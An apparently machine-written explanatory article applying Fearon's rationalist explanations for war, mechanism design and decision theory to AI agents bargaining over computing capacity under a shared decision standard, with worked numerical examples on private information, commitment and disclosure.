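# Rationalist explanations for war applied to AI agents with a shared decision procedure

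## Why costly conflict is a puzzle, and what a decision standard would fix

Rationalist explanations for war describe how two parties can end up fighting even though each weighs the costs and risks sensibly and neither enjoys fighting for its own sake. The phrase comes from international relations, where the parties are states, but the reasoning applies to any two actors who dispute something valuable and can damage each other. Researchers have since applied it to AI agents, meaning software systems that act for a company, government or person and have some freedom to bargain, threaten and do harm.

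One idea for keeping AI agents at peace is to have them all make decisions by a common standard. Whether this would work depends on why rational parties fight. A common standard might remove a cause of conflict that lies in how agents make decisions, but it is much less likely to help when the cause lies in what they know, what they want, or what they are fighting over.

### Fearon's puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from the fact that fighting uses up resources. However a war ends, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome beforehand and keeping the resources they lost by fighting. This holds even for a war that one side wins easily and considers well worth fighting, since the winner would still have preferred to get the same thing without a war. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the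 two sides from reaching a settlement.

Fearon complained that most of the familiar explanations for war do not try to show why states fail to settle instead. The absence of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose something so destructive. Saying that each side expected to gain more than it would lose does not explain the choice either, because a settlement could have given each side even more.

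Fearon set aside two other kinds of explanation: leaders who are irrational, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. He thought the second was very important in practice, but his argument treats each state as a single actor that bears the costs of its own wars. Anyone who applies the argument to AI makes the same assumption, so the analysis does not cover an agent that is indifferent to the damage its owner suffers.

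### The bargaining range

Let A and B dispute a good of size 1, and let x be A's share. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting has a cost of c_A for A and c_B for B, both greater than zero. A fight is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.

A prefers a settlement to a fight when x > p − c_A. B receives 1 − x, so B prefers the settlement when 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, which rearranges to x < p + c_B. Both prefer peace for every x that satisfies

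p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. A change in the balance of power, p, shifts the range without changing its width, unless the range reaches 0 or 1. A stronger A can expect a better deal, but unequal strength does not by itself rule out a deal.

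The two cost terms measure the damage from fighting relative to how much each side values the prize. An agent that would lose 20 units of hardware in a fight has a high cost if it barely wants the prize and a low cost if it values the prize highly. The formula therefore includes the agents' values even before we consider whether their goals conflict.

In the example used from here on, two AI agents, A and B, dispute 100 units of computing capacity. Each would lose 20 units by fighting, whatever the outcome, and would win the 100 with probability one half. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from fighting, and both do better under any split that gives A between 30 and 70 units. The numbers come from Fearon, whose example has two people dividing $100, each with the option of going to war for $20. Together the agents expect 60 from a fight, so fighting would waste 40 of the 100 units,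 which is also the width of the range of splits that both prefer to fighting.

Fearon named three assumptions behind this result and thought none of them especially strong. One is that A has a single true probability of winning, and that both sides know this even if their estimates of it differ. If those estimates are too optimistic, the agents can fail to see the range of settlements that would leave both better off than fighting. In the example, if each agent puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, each holds out for at least 60 of the 100 units, so no division satisfies both.

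Fearon also assumed that neither side likes to gamble, so each would prefer a sure half to a coin toss for everything. Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, and two risk-averse sides would have such a range even if fighting had no cost. If both sides like risk, the range can disappear. Suppose two agents have even odds of winning all 100 units of capacity in a fight. Each values a share by its square, so half the units are worth a quarter as much as all of them, and a fight costs each agent a fifth of the value of the whole. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each agent, the same as a share of √0.3, or about 55 units. Together they would need about 110 units, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. Fearon doubted that many heads of state had preferences like this, but an AI agent whose task fails unless it gets nearly all the capacity might well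 have them.

The remaining assumption is that the parties can divide the good as finely as they like, so that some feasible split always falls inside the range.

### Why agents might miss the range

If a bargaining range exists, we need to explain why the parties fought instead of agreeing on a deal within it. Fearon found three coherent explanations. With private information, one side knows something about its own strength, costs or values that the other does not, and has reason to misrepresent it to get a better deal. With a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. With indivisible stakes, the disputed good can be allocated in only a few ways, and none of them may lie in the range. Fearon took this last explanation least seriously, since parties can usually make side payments, take turns or draw lots.

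Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), extended the list of rationalist explanations for war to cover artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. His main addition is miscoordination, in which agents may know everything relevant about each other's strength and be able to keep a deal, but still fail to reach one because each has to act on a guess about what the other will insist on.

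The running example shows how sensible agents can end up fighting. Suppose each agent commits, before hearing from the other, to demanding either 60 or 40 units. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, they split the leftover 20 and get 50 each. If both demand 60, they fight, for an expected 30 each. Let r be the probability that the other agent demands 60. Demanding 60 is then worth 60 − 30r and demanding 40 is worth 50 − 10r, so demanding 60 is better whenever r is below one half. Two agents who each think the other will probably demand 40 will therefore both demand 60 and fight, even though either would have done better by conceding and taking 40.

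Clifton's full taxonomy has more branches, and Clifton argues informally that they cover every case except a few implausible ones. The argument uses the idea of an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues implies that if agents have no private information, can make commitments conditional on each other's, and can randomise jointly, then they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure by itself. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, either the agents cannot commit, or they need a lottery over something indivisible and cannot hold one, or they have private information that they cannot or will not disclose.

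In the remaining games, a good equilibrium exists but the agents do not reach it. They may settle into a worse one, like two hunters who each chase a hare because each expects the other to, when together they could have caught a stag. They may guess wrongly about each other, as in the example with the demands of 60. Or one of them may refuse to cooperate for fear of meeting an opponent that punishes cooperators and spares unconditional defectors. Clifton includes this last case for completeness but considers it implausible.

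All of this concerns conflict that both sides regret. Clifton separately considers agents that don't see conflict as a loss, such as a purely spiteful agent that wants the other to do badly, or an unforgiving one that would rather punish forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton thinks the pure cases are unlikely. Milder versions are more worrying because they shrink the bargaining range, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

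The taxonomy's claim to completeness depends on its definition of rationality, which is that an agent maximises expected utility given its beliefs, so it doesn't cover blunders. Within those limits, it is a reasonable checklist. It also gives reason to doubt that better ways of making credible commitments will be enough to prevent conflict. They would solve commitment problems, but they wouldn't help two agents who have already credibly committed to incompatible demands, and Clifton notes that they could make such clashes more frequent.

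### What a decision procedure is

A decision procedure is the rule that takes an agent's beliefs, values and options and returns an action. The beliefs and values are inputs to the rule, not part of it, so two agents can run the same procedure and act differently, just as two people can use the same tax formula and owe different amounts. In the running example, both agents might follow the rule "accept any offer worth more than a fight". Under this rule, an agent that puts its chance of winning at 0.5 will accept 35 units, while one that puts it at 0.8 will turn down 55.

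Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what the rule should be, and the choice of rule affects whether agents keep their word. Suppose A and B have agreed to split the capacity evenly, and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the agreement or seize what it can. If both keep it, each has 50. If both seize, they fight and each can expect 30. If only one seizes, it gets 70, the other gets 10, and the disruption destroys the remaining 20.

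An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses an act by its effects, and A's choice has no effect on B's. Seizing gets A 70 instead of 50 if B keeps the agreement, and 30 instead of 10 if B seizes, so A seizes either way. B reasons the same way, so they fight.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it is evidence for. If A knows that B runs the same procedure and faces the same choice, then A's keeping the agreement is strong evidence that B keeps it too. A therefore compares 50, its payoff if both keep the agreement, with 30, its payoff if both seize, and keeps the agreement. Let q be the probability that B's choice matches A's, whichever way A chooses. Keeping is worth 50q + 10(1 − q) and seizing is worth 30q + 70(1 − q), so keeping is better only when q is above three quarters. If an agent cannot verify that its counterpart has adopted the standard, its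 q may easily be lower than that.

Updateless decision theory follows the policy that looked best before the agent learned its situation. In the example so far, it agrees with evidential decision theory. They differ when the agents move in turn and a coin toss decides who goes first. Suppose B went first and kept the agreement, and A has seen this. For an evidential A, B's choice is already settled and A's own act gives no further evidence about it, so A seizes and gets 70. B could foresee this and would have seized first, leaving both with 30. An updateless A chooses the policy that would have done best if both agents had followed it from before the coin toss. "Keep if you go first, and keep if you have seen the other keep" yields 50 every time, while "Keep if you go first, but seize from an agent that has kept" yields an average of 40. So A keeps the agreement and gets 50, even though seizing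 at that point would get it 70.

A standard that named one of these theories could reduce existing disagreement among AI models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each favoured functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, in all 100 answers. But reinforcement learning on games against a twin made another model, Kimi K2.6, 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. These are stated opinions, and a model may act differently, but they suggest that training can lead agents to favour different theories without anyone intending it.

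### Three strengths of standard

"All agents run the same decision procedure" could describe proposals of quite different ambition.

| Standard | What it fixes | What still differs between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-only standard | The decision theory and nothing else | Ways of dividing a dispute, priors, reading of evidence, values, private information |
| Standard with a bargaining rule | Also how agents divide what they dispute | Priors, reading of evidence, values, private information |
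| Full standard | Also the prior (the probabilities an agent starts from before it sees evidence) and how beliefs are formed from evidence | Values, private information |

In the running example, a rule-only standard leaves open every split between 30 and 70. Two agents in mirror-image positions might still arrive at 50, because the same procedure with the same inputs returns the same demand. Real disputes are rarely this symmetric. If a fight costs A only 10 and costs B 30, then A expects 40 from fighting and B expects 20. Any split that gives A between 40 and 80 is then open, and symmetry no longer picks one out.

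A bargaining rule can pick a specific split. For example, "Give each side what it expects from a fight, then halve the rest" would award A 60 units and B 40. But applying this rule requires knowing what a fight would cost each side, and the rule favors whichever agent seems to have less to lose, so both agents have a motive to understate their costs. If both had seen the same evidence, a full decision standard would lead them to the same estimate of who would win. It would not give either agent evidence that only the other holds, or change their goals.

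### Would agents with the right decision theory simply merge?

Some people expect far more from a shared decision theory than this. The idea that AIs could merge goes back at least to *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a mailing-list message that compares AIs with corporations. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they lose some deals because one side knows more than the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has managers and staff who serve their own interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for two AIs, which could build a third to take over from both.

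In a 2017 discussion of the post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* on the online forum LessWrong, one participant asserted that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, because each could fake the source code it offers as proof of its intentions. Another replied that war is wasteful, so sufficiently rational agents would agree on how a war was likely to go and divide resources in that proportion. This participant said that even a benevolent AI and one that wanted only to make paperclips would "instantly merge" into a single system with a combination of their goals, as long as both used correct decision theory. They could build the new system in a place both could monitor and gradually hand over their resources to it.

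The reply drew directly on Fearon. Its writer granted that superintelligent agents might solve commitment problems, though nothing guarantees it, but was less willing to dismiss the problem of private information. An agent gains by exaggerating its strength or resolve when war is a real possibility. The writer also pointed out that Fearon assumes unitary actors. Part of an AI system might capture the gains from a war and leave the costs to another part, as can happen within a state.

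The defender of merging proposed a way to handle private information. When A claims a hidden advantage, B can commit in advance to giving A a larger share if an agreed check confirms it. Critics replied that admitting to a hidden advantage could itself weaken it, and that an agent with enough to hide that fighting is attractive may refuse the check for the same reason. Later theory partly supports the defender. Clifton reports that an efficient equilibrium is always available to agents that can make commitments and can disclose information on condition that the other side commits too. This leaves open whether real agents could make such disclosures and would settle on that equilibrium.

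When asked in the discussion how two AIs could combine their goals, someone answered that they would use a weighted sum, with the weights "determined by bargaining". Merging therefore turns the dispute over shares of the 100 units into a dispute over weights, and two agents can make incompatible demands about weights just as they can about computing capacity. The optimistic side also tended to treat failure as proof of irrationality, arguing that if agents predictably end up worse off than they could be, their decision theory was not the correct one. That definition makes the claim nearly true by construction, and it doesn't help someone with an actual proposal, which will name a particular theory and leave other things out.

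### The order of checks

An assessor should first establish which of the three strengths a proposed standard has, and whether each agent could verify that the other had adopted it. Considering the causes in the right order then avoids wasted work. Disclosure matters only if there is something to disclose, and differences in priors are hard to tell from differences in information until the information is disclosed. Values come late because none of the three standards affects them.

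1. Does either agent have private information about its strength or costs?
2. If so, can it disclose that information in a form the other can check, and would it want to?
3. Would either agent gain by striking first, or by breaking a deal once the balance of power has shifted?
4. If so, does the decision theory named in the standard lead agents to keep the agreement anyway?
5. Can the agents divide the stakes or, failing that, draw lots and abide by the result?
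6. Do the agents start from the same prior?
7. How far apart are their values, and do they agree on what counts as a fair division?
8. Do existing AI systems behave as these answers predict when they face copies of themselves?

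## Checking for private information about strength and costs

Even if A can verify that B runs the standard decision procedure, and can read every line of it, A may still be unable to predict what B will do. A cannot see some of the procedure's inputs, such as how much hardware B would lose in a fight, how badly B's owner needs the capacity, and how good B's defences are. A could run its own copy of the procedure on every combination of these inputs that B might have and learn what B would do in each case, but A still wouldn't know which case it was in.

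As Clifton's taxonomy implies, private information can therefore cause conflict even between agents that know everything about each other's strategies except the private facts those strategies depend on. Greater transparency about code doesn't remove the problem either. A program equilibrium is a stable pair of programs that can each read the other's code and act on it. Research has shown how such programs can cooperate where ordinary agents would betray each other. But Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that this research had neglected private information. Unless the programs can prove their private information to each other, they can only reach outcomes in which neither would gain by misreporting it.

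### A take-it-or-leave-it demand

Fearon used a very simple game to show how this leads to war. In the game, which allows no haggling, A takes some share of the disputed good, and B either accepts this or fights to reverse it.

In the running example, each agent has an even chance of winning all 100 units, and a fight costs A 20. If A knew that B's cost was also 20, A would know that B expects 30 from a fight. A would then demand 70, which is a very good deal for A, but there would be no conflict because B would get the same 30 without fighting.

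Now suppose that only B knows its cost, c, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 40. The average is still 20. Call A's demand x.

1. B expects 50 − c from a fight and keeps 100 − x if it gives in. It fights when 50 − c is larger than 100 − x, which means when c is less than x − 50.
2. A doesn't know c, but it can work out how likely B is to fight. For a demand between 50 and 90, the probability is (x − 50)/40.
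3. A gets x if B gives in and expects 50 − 20 = 30 if B fights. The demand is therefore worth 30 × (x − 50)/40 + x × (90 − x)/40 to A.
4. This simplifies to (−x² + 120x − 1500)/40, which is largest at x = 60.

| A's demand | Chance that B fights | What A expects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 55 | 12.5% | 51.9 |
| 60 | 25% | 52.5 |
| 70 | 50% | 50 |
| 80 | 75% | 42.5 |
| 90 | 100% | 30 |

A demands 60, B fights whenever its cost is below 10, and conflict follows one time in four. A could have guaranteed peace by demanding 50, but it does better on average by risking conflict. Neither agent has made a mistake, and each knows the other's rule exactly. They also agree about who is likely to win. Cases like this are why Fearon rejected the historian Geoffrey Blainey's suggestion that wars need a disagreement about relative power.

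The calculation assumes that B gives in whenever giving in leaves it better off. An updateless B might instead adopt a policy of refusing every demand above 50, and if A could foresee this, A would demand 50. But an updateless A could just as well adopt a policy of insisting on 60, and their demands would again be incompatible.

### The general condition for the best demand

In Fearon's general result, the good has size 1. As before, p is A's chance of winning and c_A is A's cost of fighting. H(z) is the probability that B's cost is below z, and h(z) is the corresponding density, which measures the relative likelihood of costs very close to z.

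Suppose A raises its demand very slightly. It gains that small amount whenever B gives in, which happens with probability 1 − H(x − p). But the increase also pushes a few more possible Bs into fighting, in proportion to h(x − p). Each time that happens, A loses the difference between its demand and what it expects from a fight, x − (p − c_A). At the best demand, the gain and the loss balance:

h(x − p) × (x − p + c_A) = 1 − H(x − p).

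In the example, in units of capacity, this becomes (x − 30)/40 = (90 − x)/40, which again gives 60. Fearon assumed that the ratio of h to 1 − H never falls as B's cost rises, which ensures there is only one best demand.

If h(0) × c_A is at least 1, A demands only p and there is no risk of war, because even a slightly larger demand would lose A more than it gained. At the other extreme, A demands the whole good if every increase in its demand up to that point leaves it better off.

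The condition also shows that the risk of war depends on A's own cost. With B's cost still uniform between 0 and 40, A's best demand is 70 − c_A/2. If fighting costs A 40, it demands 50 and never fights, but if fighting costs A nothing, it demands 70 and the two fight half the time. Fearon proved that some risk of war always remains when A's cost is small enough. An assessor should therefore worry more about private information where agents have low costs of fighting, for example if an agent whose attack fails loses only some computing time.

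### Why B's word is not enough

B's low-cost types would like A to know that their costs are low. Fearon added a stage to the game in which B can announce its cost before A makes its demand. He found that if B loses nothing by making the announcement and A doesn't choose at random among demands, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the overall risk of war stays the same.

In the example, suppose A believed B and demanded 50 plus the cost that B announced. If B's cost were 30, it would keep 20 by telling the truth and 50 by claiming that a fight would cost it nothing. B would make that claim whatever its true cost, so A would learn nothing from it.

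Fearon proved that this holds generally. A never makes a demand that is certain to cause a fight, because it could do better by demanding p, which every B accepts. If two announcements led to different demands, any B that would accept the larger demand would make the announcement that led to the smaller one instead. Only Bs that would reject the larger demand would still make the announcement that led to it, so that demand would be certain to cause a fight, and A would never make it. A must therefore make the same demand after every announcement, and it must be the demand that was best without any talk. Fearon suspected that the result also holds when A may randomise, and found no counterexample, but couldn't prove it.

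In the crisis of July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia would have had reason to give such a warning whether or not it meant to fight.

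A signal can carry information if it is so costly that a less determined party would not send it. States mobilise troops or build weapons partly for this reason. But Fearon noted that costly signals don't generally remove the risk of war and can even increase it, since they are often convincing because they make war more likely.

A rule-only standard doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because neither causal nor evidential decision theory penalizes false statements. B also benefits from keeping its cost private. If A knew B's cost, A would take everything above what B could get by fighting, and B would average 30 units. When A doesn't know the cost and demands 60, B averages 41.25.

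For the same reason, updateless decision theory doesn't automatically make B honest. If B knows it will always be the one receiving demands, honesty lowers its average payoff by 11.25 units. Honesty looks better to an agent that chooses its policy before learning which side of the game it will be on. With an even chance of each position, it averages 50 units if agents are always honest and about 47 if they are not.

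### Private costs with a bargaining rule

Now suppose the standard also tells agents to divide what they dispute in proportion to their chances of winning a fight. Each agent here has an even chance, so each gets 50. B can't expect more than 50 from fighting, however low its cost, and A expects only 30, so they never fight. A gives up the 2.5 units it would have gained on average by demanding 60, but B no longer has to reveal anything. B doesn't need to inspect A's code either, since it can see whether A's demand follows the rule.

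In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay considered every bargaining procedure that ends in either a settlement or a war and in which each side can always choose to fight. They proved that if only costs are private, some procedure always keeps the peace, whatever the known odds of winning. For example, an arbitrator could offer each side a share equal to its chance of winning.

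They also showed that if either side's cost of fighting might be as low as zero, an always-peaceful procedure has to give each side, on average, a share exactly equal to its chance of winning. It can't give an agent a larger share for having lower costs, because every agent would then claim to have low costs, and without any risk of war nothing would deter the false claim.

So a bargaining rule can't both reward low costs and keep the peace. Under the earlier rule, "Give each side what it expects from a fight, then halve the rest", each unit of cost that B admits to takes half a unit off its share, so B reports a cost of zero. If A's cost is private too, A does the same. The rule then returns an even split, and the false reports do no harm.

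An even split is safe here only because the agents have even odds. If both knew that A would win four times in five, A would expect 80 − 20 = 60 from fighting and would turn down 50. The rule therefore has to depend on the odds, which is a problem when one agent knows them better than the other.

### Private strength

Suppose A is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. The two cases are equally likely, and only A knows which is true. Both agents know what a fight would cost each of them.

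The rule that solved the problem of private costs fails when A's strength is private. To divide the capacity in proportion to the chances of winning, the agents need to know A's strength, and a weak A gains 60 units by claiming to be strong. If they base the division on A's claim, B always gets 20 units. But B knows that A would claim to be strong whether or not it is, so B still expects to win half the time. If a fight costs B 20 units, it expects to net 30 from fighting, so it refuses the division.

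Any settlement that always prevents war must give a strong A and a weak A the same share, because otherwise whichever got less would imitate the other. Call this share x, and let fighting cost each agent c.

- A strong A accepts only if x is at least 80 − c.
- B learns nothing from a settlement that is the same in both cases, so it expects 50 − c from a fight. It accepts only if 100 − x is at least that much, which means that x is at most 50 + c.

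Both conditions can hold only if 80 − c is no more than 50 + c, so c must be at least 15.

| Cost of fighting to each agent | Least a strong A accepts | Most B concedes | Shares for A that always keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 60 | None |
| 15 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 20 | 60 | 70 | 60 to 70 |

At the running example's cost of 20, peace is possible, but not with an even split, because a strong A would rather fight than accept 50. A standard that gave A 65 would prevent war. That is a generous deal for a weak A, and B agrees to it only because it can't tell whether A is strong or weak.

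Without a bargaining rule, the agents may fight even though such a settlement exists. Suppose a fight costs each agent 20 and B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. B can offer A 60, which A always accepts, and keep 40. B can also offer A nothing. A weak A expects nothing from a fight and accepts, so B keeps all 100 units. A strong A fights, and B then expects 20 − 20 = 0. Offering nothing therefore earns B 50 on average, which is more than 40, so B chooses it and the agents fight half the time. A standard with a suitable bargaining rule would prevent these fights, but a rule-only standard would not.

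Peace is harder to guarantee when strong agents are rare. If A is strong only one time in ten, B expects A to win 26% of the time and is less willing to make a large concession. Fighting then has to cost each agent at least 27 before any settlement satisfies everyone. The same problem arises in Di Giovanni and Clifton's example, where one country offers to divide a territory with another whose strength it doesn't know. If the first country thinks the other is sufficiently unlikely to be strong, it makes an offer that a strong opponent would reject, and the two go to war whenever the opponent is strong.

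A full standard doesn't change these results, because the agents in the example already agree on the prior. B's estimate is the best anyone could make without A's information.

Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own army's recent reforms. It had offered compromises, and Fearon argued that it might have got better terms if Russia had known how strong Japan was. But Russia would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japan's forces.

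### Why a better bargaining procedure does not help

A more sophisticated procedure, such as one with several rounds of offers or a mediator, cannot get around the limit of 15. Fey and Ramsay showed this using the revelation principle, a standard result in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which outcomes different rules can achieve.

Suppose two agents use some bargaining procedure, and each has a best strategy for it. A mediator could replace the procedure by asking each agent for its private information and then playing that agent's strategy on its behalf. Neither agent would gain by lying, because the mediator would then play a strategy that is no better for that agent in the original procedure. So agents can reach any result of bargaining by telling the truth to a mediator. If no such mediator can always keep the peace, then no bargaining procedure can.

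Fey and Ramsay found that when strength is private, an always-peaceful procedure exists only if the two sides' combined costs of fighting reach a threshold. The threshold is A's expected chance of winning when A is as strong as it could be, minus A's average chance of winning against B when B is as strong as it could be. In the example, this is 80 − 50 = 30 units, or 15 for each agent if their costs are equal. If costs fall short, a third party could make up the difference. If a fight costs each agent only 10, a strong A needs 70 and B needs 40, so the third party would have to add 10 units to the 100 in dispute.

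Fey and Ramsay built on Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), which studied a seller with one object and a possible buyer, each of whom knows privately what the object is worth to them. Ideally, the object would change hands whenever the buyer values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the ranges of possible values overlap, and every value in each range is possible, no procedure can achieve this without an outside subsidy while leaving both sides willing to take part. The seller has a reason to overstate the object's value and the buyer to understate it, so some worthwhile sales fail. For example, if both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best possible procedure without a subsidy makes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Getting every worthwhile sale would require a subsidy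 of at least 1/6.

The result can fail if only a few values are possible. Suppose the seller values the object at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3. If they agree to trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, they will make every worthwhile sale. The limit of 15 in the two-type example of private strength still holds, because it comes directly from what a strong A, a weak A and B will each accept.

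Two agents facing a costly fight already know that a peaceful settlement would be better for both, whereas a buyer and a seller may have to find out from each other whether there is any gain from trading. When only costs are private, this knowledge is enough for the agents to settle, because they can set the terms without asking about costs. When strength is private, A's information also affects what B can expect from a fight, so terms that satisfy a strong A may give B less than it expects to get by fighting.

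Fey and Ramsay were also stricter than Myerson and Satterthwaite about consent. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, a buyer or seller decides whether to take part before seeing the final terms and then has to accept them. Fey and Ramsay let either side see the settlement and still go to war, because no authority can force states to keep an agreement. How well their result applies to AI agents depends on whether the agents would reconsider after seeing the settlement.

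### A policy chosen before the agents know their strength

Suppose now that fighting costs each agent 10, and that both follow a policy chosen before A learned whether it was strong. Once A knows its strength, this cost is too low for any settlement to always prevent a fight. Before A knows, each agent has an even chance of winning and expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a fight. Any fixed share for A between 40 and 60 is therefore better for both than fighting, and a policy of always splitting evenly gives each of them 50.

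The limit of 15 no longer applies, because the settlement doesn't have to satisfy a strong A, only an A that doesn't yet know whether it is strong. Any positive cost of fighting makes such a settlement possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite described a similar tradeoff in trade. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had earlier found procedures under which every worthwhile sale happens without a subsidy, but someone who already knows their own value may expect to do worse under them than by not taking part.

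Here a strong A gets 50 under the policy but could expect 70 from a fight. Under causal or evidential decision theory, it fights once it knows its strength, while an updateless A that holds to the policy does not.

The policy works best if A's share is fixed in advance, as in an even split, because A then doesn't have to report its strength. A policy that gave A 70 when it was strong and 30 when it was weak would also average 50, but it would rely on A to report its strength truthfully. A could plan from the start to claim that it was strong and get 70 every time.

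An assessor also has to check what the agent is supposed not to know when it chooses its policy. If a developer gives A a prior that already puts its chance of winning at 80%, A will choose a policy of holding out for at least 70, because that looks best under that prior, and the agents will be no better off than before. A rule-only standard that names updateless decision theory allows this. A full standard can prevent it, but only if the prior it fixes excludes what each agent's owner already knows about that agent's strength.

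The result also depends on B having good evidence that A will keep to an even split even when A is strong. If B offers the split and A has not adopted that policy, a weak A accepts and a strong A fights. B then gets 50 half the time and expects 20 − 10 = 10 the other half, an average of 30. Fighting from the start would have given B an expected 40.

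## Checking whether agents can and would disclose what they know

Private information leads to fighting only while it stays private. An assessor therefore needs to know what an agent could prove about itself and whether it would gain by proving it. Proof is essential because an agent can lie when it announces its strength, but if it has to show evidence, it can only tell the truth or stay silent.

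### Why silence can give an agent away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that being able to prove something can be enough to make people disclose it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models buyers who assume that anything a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable. Economists call the result unravelling.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 80%, 50% or 20%, each equally likely, and only A knows which. Each agent loses 20 units if they fight. The standard's bargaining rule divides the 100 units according to B's best estimate of each agent's chance of winning.

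1. If A never disclosed anything, B would estimate A's chance at 50% and A would get 50 units. A strong A expects 80 − 20 = 60 from fighting, so it would refuse. By proving its strength it gets 80.
2. Once strong As disclose, silence means that A is middling or weak, and B's estimate falls to 35%. A middling A gets 50 by disclosing and 35 by staying silent, so it discloses too.
3. Only a weak A now has nothing to gain from disclosing. B takes silence as a sign of weakness and gives a silent A 20 units.

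B learns A's strength in every case and they never fight. *False Modesty* points out that, by this logic, the informed side has to disclose even mediocre or bad news, because silence would suggest something worse.

The argument fails if B doesn't know whether A could have proved its strength. Suppose A has only an even chance of being able to prove anything, perhaps because its developers never built the means. A silent A might then be a strong one without proof, so B's estimate for a silent A is 42.5% instead of 20%. Weak As benefit from this uncertainty, but strong As without proof would get only 42.5 units without fighting and expect 60 from a fight, so they fight, which happens one time in six.

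Proof may also cost too much. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) considers managers who pay to disclose information about their firms. Full disclosure is possible in its model only if every manager does at least as well by paying to disclose as by staying silent and having investors assume the worst. Some agents can also fight instead of disclosing. A strong A gets 80 minus the cost of proof if it discloses and 60 if it fights, so it won't pay more than 20 for proof.

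### Who gains from disclosure

Whether an agent wants to disclose depends on how the other will use the information. In the earlier take-it-or-leave-it game, where B's cost of fighting is anywhere from 0 to 40, A demands 60 if it doesn't know the cost. If B proves that its cost is c, A demands 50 + c, which leaves B with 50 − c, exactly what it expects from a fight. If B stays silent, it can still fight and expect 50 − c, or it can accept A's demand and keep 40. B therefore never gains by disclosing, and it loses whenever its cost is above 10. When B stays silent, the agents still fight one time in four.

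*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which one party would use full information to push the other down to what it could get without a deal. It finds that the party with evidence may end up worse off than if it had none. In the example, suppose A takes silence to mean that B's cost is 40, the highest possible, and demands 90. If B's cost is lower, B can then do no better than the 50 − c it gets by disclosing. If B discloses whatever its cost, the agents never fight, but B averages 30 units instead of 41.25.

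A rule-only standard allows either outcome, but a bargaining rule can determine which one occurs by rewarding disclosure. Under "Give each side what it expects from a fight, then halve the rest", a B whose cost of fighting is c gets 60 − c/2 units. Without proof, this rule doesn't work as intended because every B would report a cost of zero. With proof, Bs with low costs gain by showing them. Disclosure then unravels, as the remaining Bs with the lowest costs gain by disclosing in turn.

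### When disclosure exposes a weakness

Evidence of strength may also reveal other information. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) work through a case in which a country can't prove its military strength without also showing inspectors a weak point.

In the earlier case, A is equally likely to be strong (an 80% chance of winning) or weak (20%), and each agent loses 20 units by fighting, whoever wins. B's best take-it-or-leave-it offer gives A nothing, so they fight whenever A is strong. Suppose A also has a weak point in one of two places. B gains 10 units and A loses 15 if B attacks the right place, but B loses 12 if it attacks the wrong one, so B won't attack on a guess.

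If a strong A lets B's inspectors in, B sees that A is strong and offers 60, the least A would accept. But B also learns where A's weak point is and attacks it, which leaves A with 45. A does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting for an expected 60, so the agents fight even though A could prove its strength.

A secret technology can also discourage disclosure. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite an example in which a firm withholds other information because disclosing it would reveal a technology its competitors lack. They expect a similar problem with AI agents. An agent whose neural network has no cleanly separate parts might have to reveal the whole network to prove anything, and a rival could search it for flaws.

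If A could prove its strength without showing the weak point, ordinary unravelling would work again, so an assessor should ask whether agents built to the standard can disclose one fact at a time. Agents that can do this may still choose not to. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an auction in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins, much as both sides pay for an arms race. Each firm could reveal how much it values the prize, but there is an equilibrium in which neither does and the loser's money is wasted.

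### Disclosure on condition of a deal

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, A discloses only to a B that has already committed to using the information in a particular way.

1. Each agent, knowing its own private information, chooses a commitment device, such as a program that will act on its behalf. Each device can take account of the other before it decides what to disclose and what to do.
2. If both agents have chosen the agreed devices, each device discloses its agent's private information to the other.
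3. The devices then carry out the settlement agreed for that combination of facts.
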